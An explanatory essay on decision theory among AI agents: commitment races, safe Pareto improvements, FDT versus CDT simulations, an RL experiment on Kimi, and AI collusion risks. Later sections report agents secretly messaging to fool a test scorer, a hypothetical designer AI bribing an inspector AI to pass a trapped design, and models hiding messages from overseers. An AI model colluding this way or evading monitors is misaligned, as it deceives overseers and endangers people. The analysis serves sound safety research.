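Updatelessness was supposed to prevent this sort of mistake. But this agent learned what was in the box by calculating, not by looking, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how an agent should ignore the results of its own calculations. One answer is to choose a policy before calculating, but the agent then has to choose while it knows very little, and its rivals have the same reason to choose early.

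### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what happens when several agents want to commit first. He focuses on agents that care only about the consequences of their acts, not how their options came about, and calls them both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash.

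An agent that predicts a rival's commitment and adapts to it has in effect moved second, even if the rival hasn't been built yet. Yudkowsky's complaint about Son of CDT, mentioned in the previous section, was that it loses commitment races because it accepts whatever others committed to before it rewrote itself. An updateless agent can refuse to accept commitments that others made because they predicted it would give way.

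Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent with unlimited reasoning power could work out the best ones. A real agent has to decide how long to think about game theory and what other agents will do before it commits. Agents as a group would do better if they all thought longer, but each of them gains by committing before the others.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Anthony DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives an example of the danger. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has done the same.

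To see how often this might happen, suppose two systems are dividing ten units of a resource. If only one locks in a demand for 6, the other accepts 4. If neither does, they get 5 each, and if both do, they fight and get nothing. Let c be the chance that the other system locks in its demand. Locking in is worth 6 × (1 − c) on average and waiting is worth 5 × (1 − c) + 4c, so locking in is better if c is below 20%. If each system locks in 20% of the time, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. They then fight 4% of the time and average 4.8 units each.

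Greedier demands do far more damage. If the systems can lock in a demand for 9, 80% of them do so at equilibrium, the same as the share of 9-bots in the extortion war. The systems then fight 64% of the time and get an average payoff of 1.8.

Kokotajlo thinks well-meant commitments could have the same result. He imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

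The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can differ even in a simple case. Suppose two systems are dividing ten units of computing power and the second can't use more than five. The Nash solution gives them five each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 6.67 and the second 3.33. If the first system insists on 6.67 and the second on five, their demands add up to 11.67, more than the ten available. Each will treat the other's demand as an attempt to exploit it, and they will end up in conflict.

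Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might make threats like these even if people seldom do. An AI system could commit itself just by altering its code, and other agents could check that it had. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against than people and have less reason to worry about their reputation. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he says he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

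### Softening the race

One proposal for slowing a commitment race is to require a fixed waiting period between announcing a commitment and being bound by it. At the end of the period, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and may let its choice depend on what the others do. Two systems that had each demanded 60% could then back down. Parties might still race to confirm first, and the scheme doesn't stop a party from committing outside it.

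An updateless agent could also agree to revise its policy if it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. In Kokotajlo's war, for instance, each side might realise that the other had an honest but different idea of fairness. But if others know an agent will reconsider, they have a reason to hold out until it does.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that a superintelligent AI (ASI) avoid simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment, so that the rival would gain nothing by committing early. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the method might prevent a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

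An agent can also resist unfair demands only as often as necessary to make them unprofitable. If an opponent demands 9 of 10 units, the agent accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time. The opponent then averages just under 5 units and would have done better by asking for half. The agent averages about 0.55, more than it would get by always refusing. If the opponent demands 6, the agent can accept almost 5/6 of the time and average about 3.3.

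In a comment on DiGiovanni's agenda, Mikhail Samin argued that smart agents with logical decision theories would solve the bargaining problem with a policy like this. DiGiovanni replied that an opponent may already have committed to an unfair demand because it expected the agent to follow some other policy. Agents also lose out when they honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose each of two agents sincerely believes it deserves 6 of the ten units. If one proposes to take 6, the other thinks the proposer's fair share is 4, so it agrees slightly less than two-thirds of the time. Otherwise, both get nothing.

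Safe Pareto improvements don't require agents to agree about fairness. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term for changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents make the same demands as before but arrange for failed bargaining to be less harmful. An early example is the surrogate goal, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

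An agent that fears blackmail could adopt a surrogate goal by coming to care about a worthless file as much as its secret. It would then be just as willing to pay to protect the file as the secret. If deleting the file is slightly easier for the blackmailer than publishing the secret, she will threaten the file instead. If the agent refuses to pay and she carries out her threat, neither of them suffers real harm.

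Two agents that can read each other's programs could use renegotiation. Each program makes its usual demands, but if these lead to conflict and the other program also allows renegotiation, it proposes an outcome that is better for both. If the proposals match, that outcome replaces the conflict. According to the agenda, DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each agent has reason to join such a scheme and none ends up worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demands. Each is then sure of at least 40% if both demand 60%, but only 10% if both demand 90%.

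A party that expects conflict to do little harm may demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to join only if doing so wouldn't encourage the other side to demand more. How to make that condition precise is an open question.

Timing may also matter, because surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A developer could also rule them out by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. A war might then leave nobody to approve the change. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

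### Several updateless agents

A single updateless agent only has to find the policy with the highest expected value under its prior, but when two bargain, the value of each agent's policy depends on the other's. In Slepnev's game, any two numbers that add up to 10 are stable, because neither player can gain by changing only its own number. UDT doesn't determine which pair the agents should choose. Exact copies in identical positions will both write 5, but agents from different developers may start with different priors and reach incompatible answers.

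Ordinary agents can often settle on a stable outcome by watching what others do and adapting. An updateless agent can also choose a policy of waiting and adapting, but then a stubborn opponent can hold it to a payoff of 1. If it chooses a policy of never adapting, it gets nothing against an opponent that made the same choice. A threatener and its target are in similar positions, because the target wants to be known for ignoring threats and the threatener for ignoring refusals.

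No way of playing Slepnev's game is best against every opponent. If an agent X plays a copy of itself, the two share at most $10, so at least one of them averages $5 or less. If a stone with the number 9 painted on it takes that copy's place and X gives way by writing 1, the stone gets $9, which is more than X averaged in the same seat. X might give way only to natural stones and refuse those painted to exploit it, but it would have to tell them apart. If X never gives way, it gets nothing against any stone marked 9, while an agent that writes 1 gets $1.

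## Which decision theory do competition and training favour, and what do today's models do?

A decision theory could become common among AI systems even if nobody wins the philosophical argument for it. Companies might copy whichever agents earn the most, or training might strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. These two processes can have opposite effects, because competition between finished agents compares whole ways of deciding, while training often compares single acts. Greene drew the same distinction for Newcomb's problem.

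### A population that can read signals

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates a population whose members can identify a partner's type, though imperfectly, unlike the agents in the earlier example of logical and causal agents, who couldn't identify it at all. The population has 10,000 agents, divided equally between Defectors (who stand in for CDT agents), Cooperators and FDT agents. They play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. Before each game, an agent receives a signal of its partner's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and otherwise indicates one of the other two types at random.

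In each generation, agents meet in 100 rounds of random pairings. The program then copies 1% of them, with high earners more likely to be copied, and removes 1%, with low earners more likely to be removed. It also gives 0.1% a random new type.

The signal makes no difference to a CDT agent, which defects against everyone. An FDT agent cooperates if the signal says that its partner is also an FDT agent. Topper assumes that two FDT agents who see the same signal always make the same choice. With these payoffs, cooperating costs an agent 3 points and gives its partner 6, so an FDT agent that sees an FDT signal should cooperate if

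(chance that the partner is an FDT agent) × (chance that the partner also sees an FDT signal) > 1/2

At the start, this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8 points per game, CDT agents 6.1 and Cooperators 3.1. The FDT agents later dominate the population.

Topper then weakened the signal. At an accuracy of 65%, the FDT agents still took over eventually, but at 60% or below they never cooperated and did no better than CDT agents. The condition above explains why. Suppose the Cooperators have died out, f is the FDT agents' share of the population and p is the signal's accuracy. A partner who looks like an FDT agent really is one with probability

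f × p / (f × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p) / 2)

From this we can work out how common FDT agents must be before they start to cooperate:

| Accuracy of the signal | FDT share needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 62.5% |
| 65% | 47.3% |
| 70% | 34.9% |
| 80% | 17.2% |
| 90% | 6.5% |

If the two remaining types are about equally common, an accuracy of 65% is just enough and 60% is not.

FDT agents therefore have trouble getting started when they are rare. In another run, Topper gave CDT agents a large majority at the beginning. At first everyone defected and earned the same, so selection did not favour FDT, and FDT agents became more common only through mutation, which assigned types at random. Topper reports that they began cooperating when the two groups were about equal in size, which is what the formula gives for a signal accuracy of about 65%. FDT then took over. Without mutation, the population stayed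 at about nine CDT agents for every FDT agent.

The model also leaves out cheats. An agent's signal comes with its type, so no agent can send an FDT signal and then defect. In a population made up almost entirely of FDT agents with a 90% accurate signal, an agent that could do this would average 9.4 points per game while the FDT agents averaged 6.7, so cheats would spread. The impostor programs discussed earlier have the same effect.

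The model also doesn't show that agents need FDT. A simple program that cooperated with partners who seemed to be of its own type, and defected against everyone else, would have earned exactly the same without any view about what its choice implies for its partner. Topper's claim that FDT can never do worse than CDT in this environment depends on the signal. In the tournament with 99 logical agents, where the agents couldn't recognise each other, the lone CDT agent scored far more than the others.

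### Two other contests

Topper also had agents face the transparent Newcomb problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. An FDT agent averages 9,910 and a CDT agent 1,100, so FDT spread quickly even when the population began with no FDT agents at all. In six further runs, Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random. FDT soon dominated in three of them. With a large prize H, a small prize L and accuracy p, one-boxing is the better policy only if

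(2p − 1) × H > p × L

When this condition fails, both kinds of agent take both boxes and neither has an advantage.

The last contest is a guessing game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to get as close as possible to two-thirds of the average. At the start, a third of the agents guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. In the first round, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. By the end, FDT agents make up about 78% of the population and CDT agents 22%.

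This result is weak evidence about CDT. Topper's CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their estimate of the average, because they treat their own guess as independent of the others'. But an agent can treat another's guess as independent of its own and still predict it. If the CDT and FDT agents all expected one another to guess 20, the average would be 30 and two-thirds of it would be 20, so they would all be right. Topper acknowledges that his CDT agents' reasoning is "rather shallow" and that they could be modelled better.

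### Learning which act pays

Selection in Topper's simulation acts on whole agents, whereas reinforcement learning can work on individual acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies "value-based" learners, which estimate the reward from each act. After each choice, the learner moves its estimate for that act towards the reward it just received. It mostly picks the act with the highest estimate but sometimes tries the others.

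In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but can't foresee the result of a particular random choice. If the learner takes one box with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x. A full box is worth 10 and the other box always contains 5. The average rewards are:

One-boxing: 10x

Two-boxing: 10x + 5

The policy as a whole: 5 + 5x

The best policy is to always take one box, which brings 10 each time. But whatever the learner's policy is, two-boxing brings it 5 more than one-boxing. It therefore takes both boxes more and more often, and the predictor fills the opaque box less and less often. The learner ends up with 5 each time instead of 10.

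Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a policy ratifiable if every act it might choose is the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. Suppose a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose only the acts it rates highest. If it settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. In this Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. Against an opponent that always uses the learner's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. Such a learner can therefore settle only on defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against its own copy.

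Exploration leads the learner to the worse policy, because trying both acts often enough reveals the apparent improvement from two-boxing. A learner that happened to start by one-boxing and never tried two-boxing could go on collecting 10 forever.

The learner's choice also depends on what the predictor can foresee. If she predicts each individual act with 99% accuracy, including the learner's random experiments, one-boxing brings an average of 9.9 and two-boxing 5.1, so the same learner will take one box. It isn't built to follow either CDT or EDT. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because a system can make practically random choices while others learn the probabilities from its code or by sampling its behaviour.

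A company could make the same mistake as the learner when it tests its products. Suppose it is deciding between an agent that always one-boxes and one that always two-boxes, and the predictor knows only how common each version is. With the payoffs above, the company would see these results:

| How the company compares the versions | One-boxing version | Two-boxing version |
|---|---|---|
| Half the customers get each version | 5 | 10 |
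| All the customers get one version | 10 | 5 |

A company that runs both versions side by side, as in a usual trial, picks the wrong one. To pick the right one, it would have to release each version to everyone in turn, or find separate markets where people know which version they are dealing with.

Bell and colleagues give a similar example with self-driving cars. A manufacturer could have its cars drive carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on others. If other drivers don't know which day it is, careful driving may look better because it prevents accidents and adds little to the journey. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they drive carefully, drivers may cut in front of them more often, which would make journeys longer and remove some of the safety benefit. Drivers have reportedly bullied self-driving cars in this way.

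### When a learner never settles

Some learners never arrive at a fixed policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city he expects the agent to choose. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows only the agent's policy, and escaping is worth 10. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin, which lets the agent escape half the time.

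A common type of learner picks the act with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random experiments, so it never chooses evenly between the two cities. If it mostly stays in Damascus, Death waits there and Aleppo starts to look better. When it switches to Aleppo, Death goes there too, so the learner can't settle on any policy. A softmax learner also chooses acts with higher estimates more often, but its choices shift gradually as the estimates change. In simulations of a slightly different version of the problem, softmax learners reliably found the best policy if they reduced their experimenting slowly enough.

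Even softmax learners can fail to settle on a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts where the only ratifiable policy is to choose evenly among them, but a softmax learner that comes close to this policy tends to move away from it. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move as often as the learner does, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth -10. The learners kept changing the move they played most often, and Bell and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that the learners would never settle.

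Their theorems don't cover methods that adjust a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each act. Developers often train language models with such methods.

### Training a model against its own copies

The August 2026 experiment *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* used one of these methods on Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. ("RL" is reinforcement learning.) The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each describing a game against another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In one, two stalls at a one-day fair each decide whether to hold their price or cut it. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both cut, each gets nothing. If only one cuts, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Other prompts involved fishing boats, satellites or choosing a word. None mentioned prisoners, twins, cooperation or decision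 theory, but Kimi reliably recognised the type of game.

At each of 70 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each prompt. The experimenters scored each attempt by the average points its choice would earn against the other 15. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts cooperate. A cooperator faces 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, while a defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors. Their scores are:

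Cooperator: (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 = 0.47

Defector: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60

Group average: (12 × 0.47 + 4 × 1.60) / 16 = 0.75

With these payoffs, a defector outscores a cooperator by 17/15 (about 1.13) points whatever the mix in the group, so training strengthens the reasoning that led to defection and weakens the reasoning that led to cooperation. This pressure stops only when the model makes the same choice in all 16 attempts, because every attempt then earns the average score. Training thus pushes the model towards defecting in every attempt, which averages 0 points, even though cooperating in every attempt would average 1.

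Kimi's reasoning changed along with its choices. In a sample attempt at the price game from the first step, it went back and forth before deciding that its copy would reach the same conclusion it did, so it held its price. It did the same in a sample from step 35. In a sample from step 70, it noted that the same model ran the other stall but decided that slashing its price was better whatever the other stall did.

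### Did its general views change?

To test whether training on these games changed Kimi's general opinion of decision theories, the experimenters asked it to name the correct one. Across 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT after training as before.

They also used 130 questions from DTBench, a test of models' knowledge of decision theory and attitudes towards it that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. Each answer can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 had moved the other way. The net change of 22 is about 32% of the questions on which Kimi had originally agreed only with EDT. Kimi had applied what it learned to problems unlike the ones in its training. Only 3 of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved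 several parties, 3 involved another game, the stag hunt, and 3 were abstract.

Its answers still depended heavily on the wording of the question. LessWrong is well known for favouring cooperation with a copy, and mentioning it made a large difference:

| Question | Answer counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
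| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Given that most LessWrong users one-box, do you agree more with EDT or CDT? | CDT | 11.8% | 25.4% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. When the question mentioned LessWrong, the trained model tended to reason its way to the conclusion that cooperation is rational. It had acquired a tendency to favour CDT, but did not favour it consistently.

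The experimenters also asked two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the open question of which theory is correct. Each preferred FDT in all 100 answers. Before its training on the games, Kimi also preferred FDT or UDT to EDT when it didn't choose CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that stronger models have so far favoured CDT less.

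We can't infer from these answers what the models would do in a real choice. A model can learn to name FDT from the many discussions of it in its training data without following it. To find out whether a model follows FDT, an experimenter would have to vary the facts that matter to the theory. She could tell the model that it faces an exact copy of itself, a related model or an unrelated program, keep the payoffs the same, and see whether its choices change as FDT recommends. If the model cooperates equally with all three, it may have a general tendency to cooperate rather than be following FDT.

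The experiment was also limited to one model, and its designers made the games simple and the scoring direct so that any effect would be easy to detect. They think it very unlikely that developers would train commercial models on such obvious twin dilemmas. Commercial training may involve far more interaction between agents, but the pressure towards CDT could also be weaker and less consistent. A developer might also be able to remove the effect with further training. The designers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

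### Might FDT recommend defection here too?

A reader who generally prefers FDT objected that FDT should probably recommend defecting in this setting. That depends on the model's goal. If the goal is to earn the points described in the prompt, an FDT agent should cooperate in the price game, since both copies then get 1 instead of 0. But suppose the goal is to score above the group's average, because training reinforces attempts that do. If all 16 attempts cooperate or all 16 defect, none scores above average. A lone defector among 15 cooperators would score 1.06 above it.

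Under this scoring, mutual cooperation gains nothing over mutual defection, so the earlier threshold for cooperating rises to a 100% chance that the copies choose alike. Even a tiny chance that they will choose differently makes defection better, so an FDT agent and a CDT agent would both defect. However, the prompts did not describe this scoring, and Kimi reasoned about the points in the sample attempts.

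Labelling a cooperative answer "EDT" also makes EDT's advice seem clearer than it is. As we saw earlier, an EDT agent should defect against a copy if it already knows how often the model cooperates. Suppose instead that it considers every cooperation rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. It should then expect its copy to cooperate with probability two-thirds if it cooperates itself, and one-third if it defects. With the payoffs of the price game, an EDT agent should cooperate only if these probabilities differ by more than one half. Here they differ by one third, so it should still defect. It should cooperate only if it thinks the model probably makes nearly the same choice every time.

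In some of the prompts, a defector gets 10 points against a cooperator instead of 2. Always cooperating isn't even the best policy for two copies in these games, because they earn 9 points between them when only one defects and 2 when both cooperate. If each cooperates with probability p and they choose independently, each gets an average of

9p − 8p²

Each copy's average score is highest, at 2.53 points, when both cooperate with probability p = 9/16, compared with 1 point for mutual cooperation. An FDT agent that can randomise should therefore defect about 44% of the time. Even at that probability, Kimi's training rewarded defection and pushed the model towards a policy that earns nothing.

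So a model's defection in these games doesn't prove that it reasons causally. The evidence for a change in its decision theory comes from its written reasoning and its answers to other questions.

### Who gets the credit

Training favoured defection in this experiment because it credited each attempt with what its own choice earned while the other 15 stayed the same. CDT compares acts in the same way. The exact pairing method mattered little, because cooperating would still have lowered an attempt's score by a point if the experimenters had scored it against a different group.

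The result would be different if the attempts in each group shared a score. Suppose one group has 12 cooperators and another has 4, and every attempt receives its group's average, which is 0.75 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. If training strengthens the higher-scoring attempts across both groups, it will make cooperation more common, because most of the cooperators are in the first group.

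A developer can also combine the two kinds of credit. When OpenAI trained a team of agents to play the video game Dota 2, it used a setting called "team spirit" to control how much each agent's reward depended on the team's average instead of its own results. Call this setting s, and suppose two agents play the price game. Cooperating lowers an agent's own score by 1, raises its partner's by 2, and so raises their average by one half. Its reward goes up if

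0.5 × s > 1 × (1 − s)

which means that s must be above two-thirds. An agent trained this way would cooperate with a stranger as readily as with a copy, and it could do so while following CDT. All it needs is a goal that gives enough weight to its partner's score.

The effect of competition between companies also depends on whether each company judges the copies of its agent together or separately. If a company replaces every copy at once and keeps the new version only if total earnings rise, it is comparing policies, and cooperation between copies can win. If it rewards each copy separately, or adjusts one copy at a time while the rest stay the same, it will favour copies that exploit the others.

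### Pricing and negotiation

Pricing is a natural place to look for a commercial advantage. In the example of the stalls at the fair, two copies of an FDT agent would earn more than two copies of a CDT agent, but an FDT agent that mistook a CDT rival for a copy of itself would hold its price and lose 1.

But high prices in a real market would be weak evidence that the agents follow FDT. Sellers usually compete repeatedly and can see what their rivals charged before, which can give CDT agents a reason to keep prices high too. Learning agents can discover that this is profitable without any theory of how their choices are related. To find an effect of decision theory, an experimenter would need to run a single round with hidden prices and check whether sellers keep prices high more often against copies of themselves than against other agents.

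Negotiation poses a similar problem. An agent might get good deals because it is patient, reads people well, or has a reputation for keeping its word. A side-by-side trial may also mislead a company if the other side has learned how the product usually behaves. A version that breaks promises could earn more in the trial, because people still trust the product as a whole, but less once every customer has that version.

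A company deciding whether a decision theory gives it an advantage therefore needs separate evidence of what the model says about the theory, whether its choices follow the theory, and whether those choices earn more than a rival's would. Claude Fable 5's 100 answers in favour of FDT are evidence only of what the model says. In the Kimi experiment, the model became more favourable to CDT and also learned to defect, but two copies of the trained model earned less against each other than two copies that cooperated. A single trained copy among untrained ones would still have averaged 1.5 points if 75% of them cooperated, compared with 0.5 for a copy that kept cooperating.

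### Agents that helped one another

In July 2026, agents built on several OpenAI models cooperated on a large scale during a test in which they were supposed to work separately. They found a way to exchange messages and worked together to fool the system scoring them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. METR also found that some of these agents already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Duclaux and colleagues cite the incident as an example of cooperation that seemed irrational for the individual agents.

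FDT could explain such behaviour. Suppose 51 copies each have a 10% chance of passing a test. If one gives up its chance, the information it gains raises the others' chances to 15%. Before anyone knows which copy will have to volunteer, a policy of volunteering raises each copy's chance of passing to an average of

50 × 0.15 / 51 = 14.7%

An updateless agent that cared only about passing its own test could therefore agree to the policy and follow it when its turn came. A CDT agent with the same goal would refuse at that point, unless refusing meant losing the others' help.

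A shared goal is a simpler explanation for much of what happened. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and a general method of fooling the scorer would have helped all of them. An agent could gain from the others' discoveries and share its own in return. This can explain the exchange of information under any decision theory, but it is a poorer explanation for agents that helped after finishing their own work. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, has said that some agents did this after solving their tasks legitimately.

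Shared training can also explain that. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work together on a task. During training, it has also seen agents without the tools to do this find other ways to collaborate, and it believes this behaviour came from the teamwork training. If agents learned that helping the team brings reward, they might keep helping when each had its own score and there was no team. They wouldn't need to work out that their choices were correlated, or even expect to benefit.

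Of the three explanations, shared training seems the most likely for the help that brought the helper nothing, and a shared goal probably explains much of the rest. But the evidence doesn't rule out that decision theory contributed too. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving agents a chance to make a sacrifice for a copy, for an unrelated model with the same goal, and for a copy with a different goal. An agent that follows FDT for its own benefit should be more willing to help when the other's choice depends on the same reasoning as its own. One that cares about the goal should help whoever can advance it, and one with a trained habit of teamwork may help all three.

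## Could AI systems that cooperate this way shut people out?

The OpenAI agents that helped one another were also deceiving the people who had set the test. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is good for the players but may be bad for everyone else. For example, two suspects who both keep silent do well at the prosecutor's expense. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines 20 superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people, that want different things and share a world with humanity. He thinks they would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because people can't reason reliably about such systems' code.

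### How the bargain would work

In Yudkowsky's example, people ask one AI system to design microscopic machines and a second to inspect the design for traps. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the inspector secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets a dangerous design through. If the inspector can verify that commitment, both systems gain by betraying the people who rely on them, even though their goals conflict.

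This is Parfit's hitchhiker with the designer as the passenger and the inspector as the driver, so the inspector won't trust a designer that follows CDT or EDT. An FDT designer may pay, depending on how well the inspector can read it. Suppose the inspector approves the design with probability a if the designer would pay and b if it wouldn't. If s is the share on offer, paying is the better policy for the designer when

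a × (1 − s) > b

For a payment of half the universe, a must be more than twice b, so the inspector has to be choosy. Even if people offered it 1% of the universe for reporting the trap, it would gain on average by approving any design that gave it more than a 2% chance of getting half. But approving designs on such weak evidence would let cheats through almost as often as honest designers, and no designer would have a reason to pay.

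Yudkowsky also gives a version that doesn't need logical decision theory. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design. The inspector reads the code and sees that this superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the inspector. This is an ordinary commitment, which two CDT agents could make just as well.

### What the claim depends on

Decision theory is directly relevant to only one of the premises behind Yudkowsky's claim:

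| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| AI systems can tell whether another system will keep a bargain | Transparency, and the capability to understand what they see |
| A system keeps its side after getting what it wanted | Decision theory, unless something else enforces the bargain |
| The systems can agree on how to divide the gains | How far their goals and ideas of fairness conflict |
| People can't make or check the same bargains | People's capabilities and tools |
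| The systems do better without people than with them | The systems' goals, and how much people still control |

If the systems already share a goal, they don't need to bargain at all. They could work together against people under any decision theory.

Rivals can also combine against someone weaker without reading each other's code. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* considers a world with many AI systems of similar ability, whose developers hope to stay safe by playing them off against each other. The leader of a small country might try the same with two industrial powers that both want its land. If the two powers understand each other better than the leader understands either, they may recognize the plan and divide the country between them.

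### Collusion as a recognised risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can go wrong. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among systems that share a goal, and conflict is the same failure among systems with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, and Yudkowsky's coalition would be an extreme case.

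Much milder collusion already seems to happen in markets. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Research that Hammond and colleagues cite found that this raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with competition. The algorithms adjusted prices using information such as the weather and competitors' prices, without needing to read each other's code or follow FDT.

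Language models can also collude by hiding messages in innocent-looking text. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 got a secret message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The models did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, and copies of one model often would share such knowledge. Both models are now very old, and the experimenters had told them to hide a message. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that most research on AI collusion was either speculative or limited to simple settings.

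One possible remedy they list for conflict is the reasoning that leads an EDT agent to cooperate with a similar opponent. They also hope AI systems will be able to trust each other more by reading or simulating one another, although they knew of no practical use of this when they wrote. But anything that helps two honest negotiators trust each other could also help the designer and the inspector. Hammond and colleagues make this point about commitment, which they call "dual-use". For instance, a hacker who can prove he will restore a victim's files after payment will find it easier to collect a ransom.

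Duclaux and colleagues made a narrower version of Yudkowsky's claim in November 2026. Some AI safety methods have one system criticise or monitor another. The two systems are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would gain by reporting the other but both would do better if neither did. In that case, mutual cooperation between them is collusion, so Duclaux and colleagues suggest limiting what such systems can learn about each other.

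### Would AI systems read each other better than people do?

Paul Christiano, who helped design FairBot, agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately taking control from humanity. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) doubts that reading code will matter much when AI systems first begin to cooperate. He expects those systems to be so messy that they can only understand each other, or themselves, by watching behaviour and using the same tools that people use. He thinks Yudkowsky often takes something that will matter in the long run and asserts, without evidence, that it will matter soon.

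Developments since 2022 mostly support Christiano on this point. AI systems can now analyse the weights of small networks, but not those of systems as large as themselves. But this could change quickly, and the OpenAI agents cooperated just by sending each other messages.

For now, developers can usually inspect an AI system better than anyone else, because they have its weights and can run it as often as they like. A rival company's system normally can't do either. An AI system's owner also has good reasons to prevent rivals from inspecting it, since disclosing an agent's full instructions before a negotiation might reveal the lowest price it would accept. An owner could also show false code, and it is hard to prove which code is running. Hammond and colleagues point out that problems like these come from conflicting interests, so AI systems won't necessarily overcome them by becoming more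 capable.

Secrecy can break down, though, if there is a reliable way to prove claims. Suppose used-car sellers can prove their cars' quality. Those with the best cars will do so, and buyers will assume that any car without proof is worse. Sellers of the next-best cars then have a reason to provide proof too, and so on down the scale. AI systems might disclose their code for the same reason. Hammond and colleagues also describe a scheme in which an agent reveals private information only if guaranteed not to end up worse off for it.

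People use tools such as contracts, courts and audits to bargain with parties whose minds they can't read. Hammond and colleagues suggest extending these to AI agents. If every agent had a unique identifier, for example, it could build a reputation, and a court could more easily work out who was responsible for what it did. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case often understand each other better than their clients understand either of them, but they rarely conspire against the clients, partly because they could lose their licences.

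These institutions protect people only while people can enforce them. A party that expects to become much stronger can't easily make a credible promise to respect today's terms. Hammond and colleagues mention a theory that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing power and Russia had no credible way to promise restraint. An AI system that was improving rapidly would have the same trouble reassuring both people and AI systems that were improving more slowly, so this problem could also divide a coalition of AI systems.

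### Can training keep the systems apart?

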